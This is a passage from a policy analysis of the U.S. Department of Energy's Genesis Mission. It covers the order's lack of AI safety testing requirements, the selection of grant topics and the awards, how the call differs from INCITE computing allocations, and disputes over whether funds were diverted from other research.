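The Genesis order's largest omission is safety, which both DOE's plan for FASST and the Senate bill had covered. The word "safety" does not appear in the order. Its security rules protect data and computers from unauthorized access, but they do not require DOE to test whether a model gives false results, deceives its users or could help someone build a weapon.

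Some of this work continues in ModCon, which has one team for safety and security and another for evaluating models. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility says that ModCon is developing "rigorous evaluation and safety tools" and aims to make AI research reproducible and trustworthy. That is fairly close to FASST's aim, but the work depends on how DOE chooses to run one program, and DOE could close both teams without violating the order.

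## Who gets money and computing time under the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission gives grants to teams that plan to use AI to solve national challenges that DOE has chosen, whereas under INCITE, scientists propose their own research questions. The order named six priority areas for the challenges: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

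### From 134 ideas to 21 topics

In late 2024, a year before the order and while DOE was still planning FASST, its offices submitted 134 proposals for "AI Lighthouse" challenges. A first review cut these to 33, and merging overlapping proposals left 26. This history comes from training slides that Argonne hosted in July 2026, some of them by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). An AI agent appears to have compiled part of the set from archived files, so the figures of 134 and 33 are uncertain. The figure of 26 matches the list DOE published on February 12, 2026, as reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026).

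When DOE invited grant applications a month later, it offered 21 topics. Seventeen are scientific, such as cheaper nuclear power, fusion, critical minerals and the power grid. The other four cover shared needs: modernizing old simulation software, AI that can reason about science, cybersecurity, and AI models of fluid flow. The slides give no reason for the drop from 26 to 21. DOE may have kept some security challenges for its own laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration had supplied 9 of the 33 shortlisted ideas, but it was not among the six DOE offices that issued the call.

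Lockwood thinks the order's six areas implicitly downgrade basic science. The topics only partly support this. One covers particle accelerators, and another, "Quarks to the Cosmos", covers fundamental physics. But most of the others have a practical goal, and an astrophysicist can apply under far fewer topics than a reactor engineer.

ASCR, the office that funds the leadership computers, sponsors or cosponsors 11 of the 21 topics, more than any other office.

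### The $293 million grant call

DOE announced the call on March 17, 2026, with $293.76 million for two kinds of project. Phase I projects test an idea for up to nine months, while Phase II projects are larger and run for several years. Phase I applications were due on April 28, six weeks after the announcement.

Sources differ on the grant sizes. According to *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a page from the grant-search company Granted AI, Phase I pays $500,000 to $750,000 and Phase II pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. Lockwood puts Phase II at about $5 million, which is also the upper limit in a summary of the Department of Energy (DOE) call. The 12 Phase II awards DOE announced in October fit the higher range better, as they totaled $159 million, an average of about $13 million each.

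Phase I teams can apply for Phase II money until December 17, 2026. DOE announced most of the Phase I winners on July 22, so most teams have less than five months to produce results that justify a much larger grant. This schedule suits work that starts from existing data and software, but a team that first has to build an instrument or collect new measurements would struggle.

Lockwood points out two other unusual features. Applicants essentially had to include a company, and the company had to sign a legally binding letter of commitment. Earlier DOE calls had asked only for nonbinding letters of support. DOE also invited volunteers to review the applications. Lockwood suspects that so many of the usual reviewers were applying that DOE could not find enough reviewers without a conflict of interest.

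Applicants also had to show an "AI advantage". According to the LLNL slides, this means a team must describe a concrete way of working with AI and assess whether AI could do something that traditional methods cannot. The slides give a laboratory that runs its own experiments and a foundation model that makes better predictions as good examples. Adding AI to an existing research plan would not be enough, nor would a high score on a standard benchmark without a scientific result. These examples are advice to applicants, and DOE's reviewers may have been more lenient.

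The test should discourage researchers from relabeling ordinary work as AI. But it favors problems where AI makes a visible difference over more important problems that need another method.

### Who won

The 278 projects DOE chose in July involve 342 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects, DOE's laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. Companies lead only 7% of the projects but make up 46% of the participants, as one would expect if almost every team had to include a company.

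Darío Gil, who runs the mission, said the call drew about two and a half times as many applications as DOE's next largest call, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The largest award is $60 million over three years for using AI to build and operate nuclear facilities faster, more safely and at lower cost.

On October 8, DOE added the 12 Phase II projects and six more in Phase I. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the total for the first year at 297, although the two rounds add up to 296. ("Super Intelligence" is DOE's new name for the AI in these projects. It does not mean that the systems surpass human experts.)

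Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads a Phase II project to make a digital twin of SPARC, the experimental fusion device it is building in Massachusetts. A digital twin is a computer model close enough to the real machine to test ways of running it. The work fits DOE's fusion topic. For the AI advantage test, the team could have argued, for example, that a trained model can predict how the hot gas will behave quickly enough to help operators choose settings between experiments. Detailed simulations are usually too slow for this. The company would receive money and access to the Platform's models, agents and computers, but it must first negotiate terms with DOE, which can still cancel the award.

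Type One Energy, the fusion company, instead received computing time on Frontier through an INCITE award, which included no research money. The company chose its own research question and had to show that only a leadership computer could answer it.

### How the criteria differ from INCITE's

| | INCITE | Genesis grant call |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The applicants, in any field of science or engineering | DOE, through 21 topics |
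| Who may apply | Researchers from any country, whoever funds their work | Teams from laboratories, universities, companies and nonprofits, in practice with a company on board |
| What counts as merit | Mainly potential impact, plus a need for a leadership computer | Scientific merit, including an AI advantage |
| Is AI required? | No, but AI projects are welcome | Yes |
| What winners receive | Computing time and expert support | Money and access to the Platform |

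A supernova simulation that uses no AI could win INCITE time but would fail the Genesis test. A small model that helps engineers plan power grid repairs might do well under Genesis, but INCITE would probably reject it because the team could train it on a much smaller computer. INCITE suggests that anyone asking for less than a fifth of the average award consider another program.

INCITE is open to teams regardless of their funding source, so a Genesis project can apply for INCITE time like any other.

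### What changed in INCITE for 2027

INCITE's call for 2027 computing time opened in April 2026 and was its first since the president signed the order. DOE did not use the call to favor the national challenges. INCITE still offers up to 60% of the allocable time, sets aside 10% for early-career researchers, and takes proposals from all fields. *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026), a notice from Oak Ridge's computing center, OLCF, lists astrophysics, biology, chemistry and earth sciences among the fields in which INCITE seeks proposals. Neither the notice nor the call mentions the Genesis Mission.

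The withdrawal of Polaris matters little because all 15 projects with Polaris time in 2026 appear to have also had time on Frontier or Aurora, according to the breakdown by Berrill and colleagues.

Larger awards could have more effect. For 2026, OLCF (2025) gave a typical range of 500,000 to 1 million node-hours on the two exascale machines. The upper end for 2027 is 2 million. Frontier's 50 projects for 2026 averaged 740,000 node-hours, close to the middle of the old range. If awards moved to the middle of the new range, the same amount of time would support far fewer projects:

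37 million ÷ 1.25 million ≈ 30 projects

That would favor very large jobs, which include both AI training and the biggest simulations.

The application form also has a new question about whether a project needs special services, such as streaming data or near-real-time computing. The Genesis Mission's robotic laboratories would need these services. For now, INCITE is only asking which projects need them.

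INCITE planned to announce its 2027 awards in November 2026 but does not appear to have done so by December 5. The projects are due to start on February 1.

### How Genesis projects get computing time

DOE promised the July winners time on computers at its laboratories and at partner facilities. The announcement does not give the number of hours, the share of any machine or the procedure for dividing the time.

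Lux is the most obvious source. The mission's half of the machine comes to 1.75 million node-hours a year. An equal split among all 297 projects would give each one:

1.75 million ÷ 297 ≈ 5,900 node-hours a year

This equals the use of one eight-GPU node for about eight months. That is plenty to adapt a small model but far too little to train a large one from scratch. Many projects will need less, which leaves more for the others, but Lux cannot support dozens of large training runs at once.

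Teams that need more could turn to Aurora and Frontier through three existing routes, including INCITE and ALCC. ALCC gives time to projects that serve DOE's own missions, and DOE's program managers decide who gets it. If ALCC uses its full 30% share, it has about 18 million node-hours a year on Frontier. That is a large supply, even though a Frontier node is much slower than a Lux node at AI work.

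Recent changes make ALCC a better match for Genesis projects. According to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), teams can now request up to three years of computing time, the same length as the larger Genesis grants. ALCC will also take back some unused hours on November 1, 2026 and March 1, 2027 and give them to other projects. Neither change is explicitly tied to the Genesis Mission, but both would let DOE support it without further rule changes.

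The third route is Director's Discretionary time, which a center's director could give to a Genesis project without waiting for an annual competition.

DOE could also create a separate Genesis share on Aurora and Frontier. The current split of 60%, 30% and 10% covers all the computing time, so the new share would have to come out of an existing program's. Because INCITE's share is a maximum, DOE could reduce it without breaking the published policy.

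Oak Ridge National Laboratory has already chosen the first users of Discovery, which will not arrive until 2028. The laboratory's *Discovery CAAR Projects Announced* reports nine projects with early access for development. The access gives their teams more time to adapt their software, so that the machine can do useful science soon after it opens. Oak Ridge calls them scientific computing projects, which does not suggest that it limited the choice to the national challenges.

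### The dispute over the money

Lockwood argues that DOE paid for the mission's first year by relabeling money it already had. His main evidence is DOE's $320 million package of December 10, 2025, which included $79 million for SciDAC, a program that has developed scientific software for supercomputers since 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, an even older fusion facility in San Diego. Together they received 30% of the package, compared with 22% for the American Science Cloud and ModCon, the two programs building the Platform.

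The old program names do not prove that nothing changed, because an old program can pay for new work. SciDAC, for example, could have used its share for AI projects that it would not otherwise have funded. But the $320 million package was clearly not all new money for the Platform.

Lockwood believes that DOE took the money for the $293 million call from its program offices' research budgets, then made their scientists compete to get it back. He cites no document, but IFP, a think tank, largely agrees. It says most of the money in both packages came from DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, or from funds the laboratories set aside for their own research. IFP also says some came from the 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, so Lockwood goes too far if he means that none of the money was new.

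How much did other research lose? Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, another page from the grant-search company, claims that DOE moved nearly 10% of the Office of Science's budget. That looks too high. The office had $8.24 billion in fiscal year 2026:

$294 million ÷ $8.24 billion ≈ 3.6%

Adding the whole December package brings the figure to 7.4%, and some of that money stayed in the programs that already had it.

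Even a 3.6% cut could be painful, because much of the office's budget goes to running and building large facilities. DOE's high energy physics program has $1.235 billion for 2026, but only $430.6 million is for research, according to DOE slides from May. Universities get about 30% of the research money, or roughly $130 million. If DOE protects its accelerators and construction projects, a small cut to the total becomes a much larger percentage cut to grants.

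DOE is merging its programs for high energy and nuclear physics, according to a news report reposted on the forum Democratic Underground. The merger adds to physicists' worries, and nuclear physicists are especially uneasy because their program is the smaller of the two.

In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview published on November 20, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026). The July awards partly support him, because universities lead 60% of the projects, so much of the money went back to the kind of researchers who depend on DOE grants. But they have to use it for AI, and a physicist whose work gains little from AI has lost a possible source of funding. "Diversion" is a fair word for the change in the money's purpose, but less fair if it implies that the money left science.

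Officials announced far larger sums at the July summit, totaling $5 billion according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Wilkinson attributes more than $5 billion to the roughly 15 participating agencies. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion later, according to AIP. DOE's contribution to the research awards was a little over $250 million, or about 5% of $5 billion. Agencies can make such commitments from existing budgets, so the announcement is not evidence that Congress provided new money.

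Industry had pledged another $2.5 billion by November. Much of this is in services, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, which are useful to research teams but cannot cover graduate students' salaries.

### What Congress has decided

For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum. It also asked for $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.10 billion less than in 2026, according to the Department of Energy budget request. The House Science Committee calculated that all the programs under Gil would have received $8.38 billion, only $116 million more than before. This is the clearest sign that the administration wanted to pay for AI with money from other science, whatever happened in 2026.

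The cuts would have reduced funding for ASCR by 1% and for earth and environmental modeling by 76%, according to AIP. The remaining modeling work would have focused on AI and the Genesis Mission.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for the new office. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, which is 39% of that request and less than the $614 million in the mission's first two packages. A cap would presumably also limit how much DOE could move to the mission from other research.

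Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and needed more investment to reach the right scale. He also wants Congress to write the mission into law so it can outlast the current administration. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that the mission should be one part of federal research and not a replacement for the rest.

DOE may have promised more money than the 2026 call can cover. The 297 projects should cost at least $360 million over their full terms, counting $60 million for the nuclear award, $159 million for Phase II, and the minimum grant of $500,000 for each of the others. The later years of the larger projects therefore seem to depend on money that Congress has not yet provided. DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, six days before Phase I teams must apply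 for their next grants.
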